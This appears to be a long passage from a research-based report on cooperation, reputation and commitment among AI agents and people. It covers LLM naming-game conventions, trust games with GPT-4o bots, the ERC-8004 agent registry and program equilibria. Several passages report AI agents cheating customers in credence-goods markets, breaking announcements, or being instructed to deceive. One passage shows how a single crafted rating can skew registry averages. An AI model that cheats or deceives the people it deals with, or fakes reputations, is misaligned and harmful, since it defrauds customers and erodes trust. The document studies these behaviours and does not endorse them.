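Language models can develop conventions that nobody designed, much as the Hanabi agents did. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. Each interaction paired two agents at random, and each agent chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent remembered only its last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention a wider population. Even so, with three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

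Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual agents had no clear preference. When the choice was between Q and M, a single Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, but all 40 groups settled on M. The bias came from how agents reacted to their first few partners. An agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. Without a bias, an agent with the opposite history would have chosen Q just as often, but it did so only 45 per cent of the time. A developer who tested one agent at a time, without any history, would have missed this. The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its groups chose the same letter in 26 of 40 runs, which could be due to chance.

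Ashery and colleagues then tested how easily a few agents could overturn an established convention. They added agents that always used the other letter. In an earlier experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough to overturn a convention. The table shows how many committed agents it took with each model.

| Model | Group size | To overturn the favoured letter | To overturn the other letter |
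|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without outside pressure. The models are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents had shorter memories and the researchers ran that test only three times.

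A small minority can succeed because agents remember so little. With five committed agents in a group of 24, an ordinary agent meets one of them in about 22 per cent of its interactions. About 7 per cent of the time, at least three of its last five partners were committed agents. If some agents in that position switch letters, the rest meet the new letter more often, and more of them switch.

Critics objected that the models might have learned the naming game from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points in response to the collective bias and the tipping points. Learning about the game in training would not obviously explain why groups made up of copies of one model always prefer M to Q.

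*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) gives a different reason for caution. In its version of the game, several models matched from the first interaction because every agent took the first name on the list, so they did not need to form a convention. Ashery and colleagues had avoided this problem by shuffling the list for each agent. In the newer tests, the size of the minority needed to change a convention also varied by model. It was 20 per cent for two models and 30 per cent or more for five, while two others did not change at any proportion tested.

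All these agents gained by agreeing, so the results apply to conventions, not to norms that require sacrifice. They don't show whether a population of machines would keep contributing to a shared pool when each could earn more by giving nothing.

### Adding people to the population

Experiments with language models alone also can't show whose convention a mixed group will adopt. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, began with pairs. One partner described a tangram, an abstract figure made of simple shapes, and the other tried to pick it out from a grid of ten. They played 50 turns, swapping roles each time.

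Pairs of people improved from 81 to 93 per cent correct, and their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 agents improved from 56 to 99 per cent, but still used 56 words. Mixed pairs improved from 54 to only about 70 per cent. People tended to say what a figure looked like, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 relied more on listing its shapes. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons and keep its messages short. Mixed pairs then used about as few words as human pairs, but were still less accurate. As in Hanabi, both kinds of player did better with their own kind, even though here they shared a language.

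Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied groups of 24 instead of pairs. In each of 40 rounds, everyone was given a new random partner and described the same tangram in one sentence. The more similar two partners' sentences were, the more both earned. The last column shows how similar the group's final descriptions were, with 1 meaning identical.

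| Language-model agents | People | Final similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.73 |

One group of each composition is too little evidence for Chen and colleagues' conclusion that a few agents help people agree, a moderate number disrupt agreement, and a large majority restore it, with the agents determining the convention. Members of a group influence one another, so each group provides only one result, however many people are in it. Another group with eight agents might have agreed easily, and a group with eight agents from a weaker model reached 0.73.

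The evidence about whose descriptions prevailed is more convincing because it fits what Jones and colleagues saw in many separate pairs. The group with three AI agents settled on descriptions with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". People in the group with 18 agents agreed less with the final description, even though they had come to use it. In the groups with up to 12 agents, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought it came from an AI. That reluctance disappeared in the group with 18, although this finding is based on only six people.

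None of these experiments tested whether committed machines can overturn a convention that people have already established. Chen and colleagues came closest when they told eight agents to stick to their own wording from the start. The group agreed less than it did with eight ordinary agents, but the committed agents had more influence on the ideas in the final descriptions. The 2 per cent and 67 per cent figures from machine-only populations are therefore weak evidence about a workplace or an online forum that includes people.

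A group of machines may still act rather like a committed minority even if no one instructs it to. In Chen and colleagues' groups, the agents' descriptions resembled one another before the first exchange and changed less than people's did afterwards. People often judge how widely others accept a norm by how many seem to follow it, but 18 copies of one model do not provide 18 independent opinions. Members of a forum could reasonably count them as one opinion if they could tell which accounts ran the same model.

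## Reputation: choosing a machine partner by its record

Knowing which accounts run the same model would also help people choose a partner, because one account's past behaviour would be evidence about the others. People already choose human partners by their records, for instance when they hire a plumber with good reviews. Choosing machines this way works only if people learn from a machine's record and the record reliably predicts what the machine will do next.

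### Choosing between a bot and a person

In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 975 people in Britain and the United States play a trust game. Each group had five selectors and ten candidates. In every round, each selector received 10 points and met two candidates picked at random. The selector could ask them both one question, read their replies, and either keep the points or invest them in one candidate. An investment tripled to 30 points, and the chosen candidate decided how many to return. The other candidate got nothing.

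In the mixed groups, half the candidates were people and half were bots run by GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers gave the bots the rules and an invented personality but no strategy, and the bots could not learn between rounds. The bots were generous, returning 19.1 points on average in the first study, while human candidates returned 11.4. A selector therefore gained about 9 points by investing in a bot and little more than 1 by investing in a person.

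Nobody told the participants in this study that some candidates were bots, and selectors chose bots and people about equally often. Selectors could have distinguished them by message length, which averaged 120 characters for bots and 48 for people. A selector who always picked the longer reply would have chosen a bot in 95 per cent of the rounds that offered one.

In the second study, which lasted ten rounds, half the groups saw an icon that identified each candidate as a person or a bot. The third study repeated this over 18 rounds.

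| Study and stage | Chose a bot | Chose a person | Kept the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, no icons, all rounds | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| Second study, icons, first two rounds | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| Second study, icons, last five rounds | 54% | 39% | 7% |
| Third study, no icons, last nine rounds | 50% | 41% | 9% |

The change in the second study is larger than it looks in the table, because selectors often had no choice between a bot and a person. Each group had five of each, so about two rounds in nine offered two bots and another two in nine offered two people. Allowing for this, selectors who saw the icons and could choose either picked the bot roughly 30 per cent of the time at first and 60 per cent later.

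### Why disclosure first hurt and then helped

In the first two rounds with icons, selectors chose people more often than bots, even though they expected more points from a bot (13.7) than from a person (12.1). They seem to have started with a preference for dealing with people and given it up as they learned that it earned them fewer points.

The icons made that learning possible. Jiang and colleagues explain it with a standard model in which people adjust their expectations by a fraction of the difference between what they expected and what they got. Suppose a selector expects 12 points from everyone, invests in a bot and gets 19. If she adjusts by a fifth of the difference, she now expects 13.4 from bots and still 12 from people. Without the icon, she may credit people with some of the bot's generosity, and later blame bots for a person's meanness. In the first study, selectors ended up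 expecting nearly the same from both, so they underestimated bots and overestimated people.

By the last round of the second study, selectors who saw icons expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from people, according to *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, the same team's conference paper on the first two studies. These selectors also learned to believe the bots' promises and to discount those of people, who often promised more than they returned.

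The evidence for the reversal is fairly good. Each condition had only 15 groups, and in the second study the early preference for people and the later preference for bots were both narrowly significant (p = 0.038 and p = 0.045), but the third study found the same pattern. The third study also complicates the case for disclosure, because the bots overtook people over 18 rounds even in groups without icons. Jiang and colleagues report that selectors in those groups increasingly kept their points, though they still invested in about nine rounds out of ten.

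In the bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, by contrast, the penalty for players labelled AI did not clearly shrink over ten rounds. Those players were really people who bargained much like everyone else, so experience gave their partners no reason to view them more favourably. GPT-4o was generous, so people gained by learning how it behaved. A label that lets people learn how machines behave will help the machines only if they behave better than people expect. Jiang and colleagues found that five other language models were similarly generous under the same instructions. But a company could instruct its agent to return as little as possible, and the icon would then help people avoid it.

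People also choose partners for reasons that a record of points leaves out. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (2022) describes three experiments in which people's impressions of an agent's warmth and competence helped predict which agent they preferred, beyond what its score predicted.

### A record for bots in general

No candidate in these experiments had an individual record. Players were anonymous and changed partners every round, so selectors could learn only how bots or people behaved in general. That was good enough for judging bots, because they all ran on the same model and their returns in a given round typically differed from their average by only about 3 points, roughly half as much as human candidates' returns did.

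A shared record gives each member of the group little reason to behave well. A person who returned more points improved the reputation of all five human candidates but was the only one who gave up those points. As selectors turned to the bots, human candidates in the second study returned less instead of competing. Companies whose agents run on the same model would have a similar problem, because each could profit from a stingy agent while the others shared the damage to the model's reputation.

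An individual record works better when three conditions hold, and software can fail all of them. A plumber's reviews restrain him because he will still be the same plumber next year, future customers can read them, and he loses income if they are bad.

An AI agent's name does not reliably identify the agent behind it. An owner can delete an agent with a bad record and launch an identical one under another name, or run a thousand copies under a thousand names. A developer can also replace the model overnight and keep the name, so that last month's ratings describe a program that is no longer available. A plumbing firm may change its staff too, but seldom all at once.

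A model's record may also be hard for others to see or interpret. One model can serve millions of users, each of whom sees only their own conversations. If one company tells the model to treat customers fairly and another tells it to get the highest price, its average record won't accurately describe how it behaves for either company.

An AI agent probably loses nothing that matters to it when its owner deletes it. A bad record can therefore deter misconduct only if somebody who controls the agent, such as its owner or developer, bears the loss.

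### The price of a new name

Economists studied disposable names long before AI agents used them. In the simple model of indirect reciprocity given earlier, helping benefits the helper only if enough partners know the helper's record, and when someone takes a new name, no partner does. Friedman and Resnick (2001) argue in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* that a good deal of cooperation can still survive if, by convention, newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players.

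Suppose players face the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, meet a new partner every round, and can see whether the partner's name is new and whether the partner has ever cheated under it. If they trust every new name, an agent can defect, drop its name and start again under a new one, earning 37 points a round instead of the 30 it would get by cooperating.

Now suppose established players defect against newcomers, and newcomers have to cooperate in their first round anyway. An established agent that cheats still gains 7 points, but it begins its next round under a new name and gets 0 points instead of 30. If there is an 80 per cent chance of a next round, it loses 24 points on average, so it does better to keep its name. A newcomer must also prefer cooperating in its first round to defecting under a new name every round, which earns 17 points each time. It will if the chance of another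 round is above 17/30, or about 57 per cent.

The drawback is that honest newcomers also lose 30 points. Friedman and Resnick consider some such penalty unavoidable wherever people can choose whether their reputation follows them. A few badly paid jobs may not matter much to a plumber with a long career ahead of him, but an agent launched for one afternoon's work might never make up the loss.

The alternative is to charge for names. In this example, a cheat gains 7 points and has an 80 per cent chance of needing a new name for another round. A fee of more than 7/0.8 = 8.75 points therefore makes it unprofitable to cheat and start again, so others can trust newcomers from the first round. But the right fee depends on how much an agent could gain by cheating, and a fee high enough to protect a house buyer would shut out agents that sell weather reports for a penny.

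A third approach is to limit how many names each person can have. Ford and Strauss, two computer scientists at MIT, argue that online accountability usually fails because identities are disposable, not because people are anonymous. They propose "pseudonym parties", which people attend in person to get one online persona each. An agent can't attend, but its owner can, and all of the owner's agents could then share that persona's record.

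### Proposals for identifying agents

In the 2024 paper *IDs for AI Systems*, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for running instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session. Each identifier would lead to information about the instance and the system behind it. They compare this with aviation, where people can look up information about a particular Boeing 747 and about 747s in general. A customer could check whether the system had a safety certificate, and an investigator could find out whom to contact if it malfunctioned.

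In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues describe the wider arrangements that such identifiers would need. These include a reliable link between the agent and a person or company that answers for it, and certification, in which an outside body vouches for claims about how the agent behaves. They also propose channels for reporting incidents and ways to undo an agent's harmful actions. Neither paper tests whether people would use these designs or behave better because of them.

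*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) gives a more specific list of what an identity should tie together for agents that handle money: the operator, the address of the service, the model or software version, the authority to spend from a particular wallet, the permitted tasks, and evidence of past behaviour. Including the version would show when an operator replaces the model without saying so, provided someone checks that the operator reports the version truthfully.

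### ERC-8004, a public registry

The most ambitious registry in use is ERC-8004, which De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, first proposed for Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public database that thousands of computers maintain jointly so that nobody can quietly alter old entries. The standard has three parts:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file, which its owner writes and can change. The file describes what the agent does and how to reach it.
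- The reputation registry stores ratings. Each consists of a number, up to two labels for what the number measures, and optionally a link to further details such as proof of payment. Raters can withdraw a rating, but it remains visible.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A checker might put down a deposit and run the job again, for instance.

Nobody has to vouch for most of what is in an AI agent's record. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification acknowledges that the system can prove that a file belongs to a registered agent, but not that the agent can do what the file claims. An owner can also sell the agent's identity, and because ratings are filed under the agent's number, the buyer would presumably get its good record too.

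The designers changed the rules on who may rate an agent. In earlier drafts, a client could rate an agent only if the agent had authorised this when accepting the job. This kept out strangers, but an owner could still authorise fake clients. The version now in use lets anyone rate an agent except its registered owner and operators, who can get round this ban by opening another wallet.

### What the ratings were worth by May 2026

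For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May. The validation registry was not yet running on any of the three.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
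| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents were little more than names. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations but little activity. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis posted on an Ethereum research forum, reports that agents rarely rate one another.

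A high score may mean little. QuickNode (2026), a blockchain services company, displays a June 2026 rating that gave an agent 95 for "successRate" on a task described as reviewing the agent's registration and checking that it responded. The agent's advertised job was to detect fake accounts, but nothing in the description suggests that anyone had asked it to find one. QuickNode also displays a rating made eight days later from a different wallet, which gave another agent 81 for "accuracy" with an identical task description.

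Faking a reputation is easy as well as cheap. The registry's own summary is a plain average of the selected ratings. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single rating of

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any target τ. An agent with ten ratings that average 95 falls to 20 after one rating of 11 × 20 − 10 × 95 = −730, which the registry accepts because it has almost no limit on size. Even if ratings could not exceed 100, one perfect score would lift the median agent's average to 90. Different kinds of number also get mixed up. Most of the ratings above 100 on Base were labelled as revenue, so averaging them with scores out of 100 gives a meaningless result.

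The designers foresaw part of this problem. They warned in their specification that fake raters could distort unfiltered averages, and they expected other services to work out which raters deserve trust. Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist.

The figures on coordinated raters are less certain than the rest. Xiong and colleagues flagged raters whose wallets had received their first money from the same source. This test may also flag some honest strangers who withdrew money from the same currency exchange. Many of the flagged raters also gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents, which suggests automation. But where an agent on BNB Smart Chain had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones typically lowered its average, by a median of 9 points, so some of the flagged activity may be careless mass rating rather than an attempt to promote anyone.

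There was also little money at stake. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received 70 cents in total. They point out that this is 259 times the cost of a fake rating, but a cheat gains only what a better score adds to its earnings. The study shows that the ratings were poor evidence, but it can't show how many customers relied on them or whether anyone lost money as a result.

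### Could the ratings be repaired?

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a real payment or task, that the summary use a median instead of an average, and that each rater have limited influence. They would also make influence cost more when more is at stake, for instance by requiring a deposit that a dishonest rater forfeits.

Each change would help, but some less than one might hope. An owner can pay his own agent from a second wallet, which produces a genuine payment and costs him only the fees. A median resists fake ratings only when there are plenty of honest ones. The average rated agent on Base had about four ratings. Even if all four were honest, five fake ones would control the median and cost less than two cents.

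Cheap ratings also undermine Friedman and Resnick's convention, which works only if newcomers have to earn their standing. At these prices, a new agent can buy a record that makes it look as though it has already earned its standing. Tying ratings to the raters' own established names would make this harder, so a registry has to identify customers almost as carefully as agents.

### Whose reputation should it be?

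A record could belong to a single running agent, to the model, to the developer, or to the person or company the agent represents. The best choice depends on what people want to predict from the record and on who can be made to care about it.

The record of a single agent is useful for tracing what went wrong, but it does little to deter bad behaviour, because the owner can discard the agent. A model's record is more useful for judging competence, since copies of one model tend to make similar mistakes. It is a weaker guide to honesty. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues described earlier, language models told to maximise their own payout broke more than half of their assigned announcements, but they might behave quite differently under other instructions.

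An AI developer's reputation works like a hotel chain's brand. A traveller can choose a hotel in an unfamiliar town because she knows the chain, and the chain has a reason to keep up standards because one bad hotel loses it bookings elsewhere. An AI developer can lose customers in the same way, and it can correct a fault in every copy at once. But unlike a hotel chain, the developer lets each customer rewrite the instructions its agents follow. If a landlord tells his AI agent to lie about damp in a flat, the developer's brand is a poor guide to what the agent will say, and it would be unfair to put all the blame on the developer.

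Professional licences address both competence and misconduct. A doctor has to pass an examination, practises under her own name, and can lose the right to practise. A licence for an AI agent would need new rules. A doctor is much the same a month after her examination, but an agent may be running on a different model by then, so its licence would have to name a version and lapse when the version changed. A ban would also have to cover the agent's owner, who could otherwise register a copy.

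The record of an agent's conduct should therefore usually belong to the person or company that instructs the agent and keeps what it earns. That party still exists after the agent is deleted, and it loses business if the record is bad. But a tenant who rents a flat once every few years has hardly any record, and may not want every landlord to see it. He may also have to answer for mistakes by a model he didn't build and can't inspect.

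It makes sense to keep two records in such a case. One would describe how well a particular version of the model does the job. Anyone who hires that version could consult the record and add to it, and a tenant would mostly need it when choosing which agent to send. The other would show whether the tenant or landlord has honoured the agreements made in his name, whichever agent he used. A landlord would mostly need the tenant's record of this kind when deciding whether to accept an offer.

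## Commitments that software can make and people cannot

A landlord with a clean record may still cheat when one deal is unusually valuable, and a tenant renting for the first time has no record. A commitment can help in both cases because it binds a party in the current deal.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma described at the start, a player who makes a binding commitment to cooperate only if the partner cooperates removes the partner's reason to defect, even if the two never meet again and nobody else hears what they did.

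People find it hard to make binding conditional commitments. Two players can each say "I'll cooperate if you will," but if they choose at the same moment, neither can see the choice their own is supposed to depend on. Either can also change their mind. A program, however, has a fixed text that another program can read before either acts.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, worked out what follows if each player hands in a program instead of a move. A computer gives each program access to the other's text and runs both. The simplest useful program is

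If the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit it, the texts match and each gets 30 points. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 17. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The threat works within a single round, whereas Grim can punish only in later rounds.

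The same idea supports many other deals. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach with their own strategies, provided no player gets less than the lowest score the others could force on them, which is 17 points here. For example, one player could always cooperate while the other defects 43 per cent of the time, in which case the first would average about 17 points and the second about 33. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the players still have to settle on a deal before the programs can enforce it.

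The simplest program is also fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that two groups of programmers might write slightly different versions, which would then defect against each other. An extra comment in the code is enough to cause this. The Hanabi agents had a similar problem, as they did well with their own copies and badly with equally competent strangers. Everyone could adopt one published text, but a firm that fixed a bug in its copy would then lose every partner that hadn't yet made the same change.

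### Running the other program

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that responds to what the other program does, however it is written:

With a small probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy its move.

Suppose two copies, A and B, meet, and ε is 0.05. A usually simulates B to find out what B would do, the simulated B usually simulates A, and so on. If ε were zero, this would never end. Because each program in the chain has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating without running a simulation, the chain stops after 19 simulations on average. The last program cooperates, the one before it copies that move, and so on back to A, so the two copies always cooperate.

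A program that always defects gains very little from the exception. It meets a cooperator 5 per cent of the time and a defector otherwise, so it earns

εT + (1 − ε)P = 0.05 × 37 + 0.95 × 17 = 18.

That is 1 point more than mutual defection would bring and 12 fewer than mutual cooperation. In general, defecting doesn't pay as long as εT + (1 − ε)P ≤ R, which rearranges to

1 − ε ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

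This is the condition for cooperation under Grim, with 1 − ε in place of δ (the chance of another round). With these payoffs, any ε up to 0.65 satisfies it. Oesterheld likens the program to tit-for-tat. The simulation takes the place of the previous round, so the programs in effect simulate a repeated game before they play the single real one.

The ε program can also cooperate with programs that work quite differently. Other researchers had designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that one of these forms a cooperative equilibrium with the ε program. Proofs are less practical than simulation, however. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas simulation only requires running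 it.

Simulation becomes difficult with three or more players. If each program runs both others 95 per cent of the time, every run starts 1.9 more on average, so the number of runs can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which limits the depth of the simulations in advance.

A more practical difficulty is that a company would have to hand over a runnable copy of its negotiating agent. A rival could then test the copy with a thousand different offers to find the highest price it would pay. A neutral computer could run both agents and reveal only their final moves, but both companies would have to trust whoever operates it.

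### Language models in open-source games

For a long time, mostly theorists studied open-source games, in which programs can read each other's code. Glass (2026) reports in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that programs in a 2013 tournament received one another's code, but the top three ignored it and played at random. Language models have made such games more practical because they can interpret code they have never seen before.

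In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models predict a program's behaviour from its code. The models read 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed the comments and strategy names, and 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

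That accuracy is impressive for a 2025 model, but one error in eight cases is a lot for someone deciding whether to rely on a commitment. The people who wrote the programs were also not trying to mislead a reader, and a dishonest negotiator would be. Models were less accurate with programs that make random choices, which is a problem for the ε program because it makes them too.

In a second experiment, copies of the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each copy was told either to maximise its own score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to use deception where it helped. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and before each new match the models could read their opponent's last program and write a new one of their own. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

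Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can hurt each other by taking each other's coins, agents that simply maximised their score took over.

These results are weak evidence that reading code supports cooperation, because each match has ten rounds and a program can punish defection by defecting in a later round. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they came to rely on simple rules such as tit-for-tat, which need only a record of past moves.

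In Glass, each player's strategy was a short document in plain English instead of code, and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 applied it. In each encounter, one player either shared a sum equally or took all of it, and a strategy could make this choice depend on what the other player's document said. Each of the nine strategies played every strategy, including itself, once in each role. The table lists four of them in order of final score.

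| Strategy | Final rank | Shared with | Received a share from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share if the other would share with me | 1 | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Share with cooperators, but not with those who share with everyone | 2 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Always share | 8 | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Always take | 9 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Under Glass's scoring, receiving one share made up for giving about five, so a strategy did well if it led others to share. The strategy of always taking failed to do this because most of the other strategies Glass had chosen were conditional. It would have scored better in a population with more unconditional sharers.

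The winning rule also leaves the outcome open when both players follow it. If each shares only if the other would, they could consistently both share or both take. Claude settled on sharing, but nothing in the documents required it. The ε program avoids this ambiguity because its chain of simulations has to end in cooperation.

Claude applied every document as written, so no player could publish one strategy and follow another. The tournament therefore shows how valuable a readable strategy can be when someone other than the player enforces it.

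### When one player is a person

People have no source code to hand over. A woman selling her car could write down her strategy, but nothing would make her follow it unless she let a program act for her. A buyer's agent could simulate her only roughly, based on how she or other sellers had behaved before.

She would find it nearly as hard to check the agent. Most people can't read code, and those who can would still have to confirm that the company runs the program it has published. If the agent is built on a language model, its behaviour depends mainly on billions of numerical weights, from which a reader can learn very little. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents avoided this problem by writing a short program that played for them, but a program that short probably couldn't handle a conversation about a used car. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, assumes that no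 agent, human or machine, can observe another's inner workings. On this view, agents can only go by what others signal and how well they have kept their promises.

However, the two parties don't always need to know each other's strategies. If the person moves first and the machine can see what she did, only the machine has to commit itself. In the Trust game described earlier, the second player can give both players 70 points or keep 100. A person who was sure the agent would split the points evenly would have good reason to trust it, and the agent wouldn't need to know her strategy. Many services work in this order. For example, a driver leaves her car at the garage, and the mechanic then decides what to repair and what to charge.

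### Experts who choose their AI's objective

Economists call services like car repairs credence goods, because the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, created markets of this kind with people recruited online in the United States. Each market had four expert sellers and four customers, who dealt with each other only once.

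Each customer had a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and earned 10 points minus the price if the expert solved it. An expensive treatment cost the expert 6 points and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small one. Experts posted a price for each treatment. Customers then picked an expert or took 1.6 points for staying away. Without further rules, an expert could give everyone the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

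In markets with only human participants, efficiency (total earnings as a share of the maximum possible) was 61 per cent. When the experts were copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instructed to maximise the expert's earnings, it was 37 or 38 per cent, depending on what data the model had seen. Between 44 and 50 per cent of customers approached these AI experts, and 66 per cent approached human ones. Customers had good reason to stay away from the AI experts, because one version charged 5 points and always gave the cheap treatment. Half its customers paid 5 points for nothing, and the average customer broke even.

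Erlei then let human experts decide whether to delegate their prices and treatments to the model. In some markets, the model's objective was always to maximise the expert's earnings. In others, experts who delegated could choose the objective, such as maximising the combined earnings of expert and customer, or being fair to both. Customers always saw who had delegated, but only half of them saw the model's objective. The table shows the results for markets without further rules, including average earnings per person.

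| AI's objective | What customers saw | Efficiency | Customer's earnings | Expert's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert | Objective disclosed | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the expert | Objective hidden | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always selfish | Objective disclosed | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always selfish | Objective hidden | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Choosing the objective raised efficiency only if customers could see the choice. When they could, the share who went to a selfish AI fell from 53 to 11 per cent, and the share who went to one that maximised combined earnings rose from 20 to 58 per cent. Customers did worst with a selfish AI whose objective was hidden, earning 1.2 points when they would have had 1.6 by staying at home.

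Disclosure helped customers even when every AI was selfish. Fewer customers approached an expert (56 per cent instead of 70), and those who did chose a human more often. Customers earned almost a point more on average, although the market would have looked worse if judged by the number of completed deals.

The study's main limitation is that Erlei guaranteed the disclosures were true. Experts earned the most in the market with hidden selfish objectives, so a real expert would be tempted to advertise a generous objective and install a selfish one. Erlei expects customers to treat such claims as unreliable unless a regulator enforces them. The experts also didn't know that customers might see their choice, so the study doesn't show what they would have chosen to attract business.

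An objective is also a looser commitment than a program, because a customer who reads it still has to guess how the model will apply it. In simulations with AI customers, a model whose objective was to maximise combined earnings overcharged 92 per cent of the time when the law required it to solve every problem. This was consistent with its instructions, since overcharging moves money from one party to the other and leaves the total unchanged. Another model, instructed to care only about fairness, still gave the cheap treatment to about half the customers with big problems when customers could verify which treatment they got.

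Liability, a much older remedy, worked at least as well as disclosing the AI's objective. When experts were liable for solving the problem, efficiency reached 84 per cent in the human markets and about the same with AI experts. With liability in place, showing customers the AI's objective made no significant difference. Disclosure is therefore most useful where liability is missing or hard to enforce, as it may be for financial advice that turns out badly ten years later.

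### Does delegating make people behave better?

People can commit themselves by handing a decision to a program, if they can't step in later. Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) tested this with groups whose members contributed to a common fund over several rounds. If the fund fell short of a target, everyone would probably lose the money they had kept. Groups were more successful when their members had delegated their choices to agents in advance. The researchers suggest that delegating kept people from giving in to temptation halfway through and from retaliating when others seemed to contribute too little.

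In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues asked participants to report die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they made the reports themselves. Only 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they delegated the reports to a machine by choosing a point on a scale between accuracy and profit. More people were honest when they instead had to write explicit rules for the machine to follow.

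Participants faced different problems in the two experiments. In the fund game, delegators risked losing their own money if the group failed, and delegation helped them with the difficult part, which was sticking to a sensible plan for several rounds. The die-rolling task required no such plan, and lying cost no participant any money. There, delegation mainly made lying more comfortable, because participants could ask for more profit without typing a false number.

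Both patterns may be present in Erlei's experiment. In the human-only markets, only about 30 per cent of experts intended to cheat any customers. Yet a large majority of experts delegated when the only AI on offer would maximise their own earnings, so some of them probably delegated to an AI more likely to cheat customers than they were. When experts could choose the AI's objective, more of them delegated, and a small majority of those chose one that took the customer's earnings into account.

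Whether delegation makes people more or less honest depends partly on what they are asked to specify. Asking a landlord how hard his agent should push for profit encourages the kind of vagueness that Köbis and colleagues found. Asking whether the agent should mention the damp makes him decide whether to conceal it. If the tenant can also see his answer, and he can't change it after she has signed, it becomes a commitment to her as well.

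### Signed mandates for payments

Payment systems now use a more modest kind of software commitment. Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 so that AI agents could buy things and merchants and banks could check that someone had authorised the purchase. It relies on mandates, which are digital records that a person or company signs with a cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature, which no longer matches if somebody alters the record.

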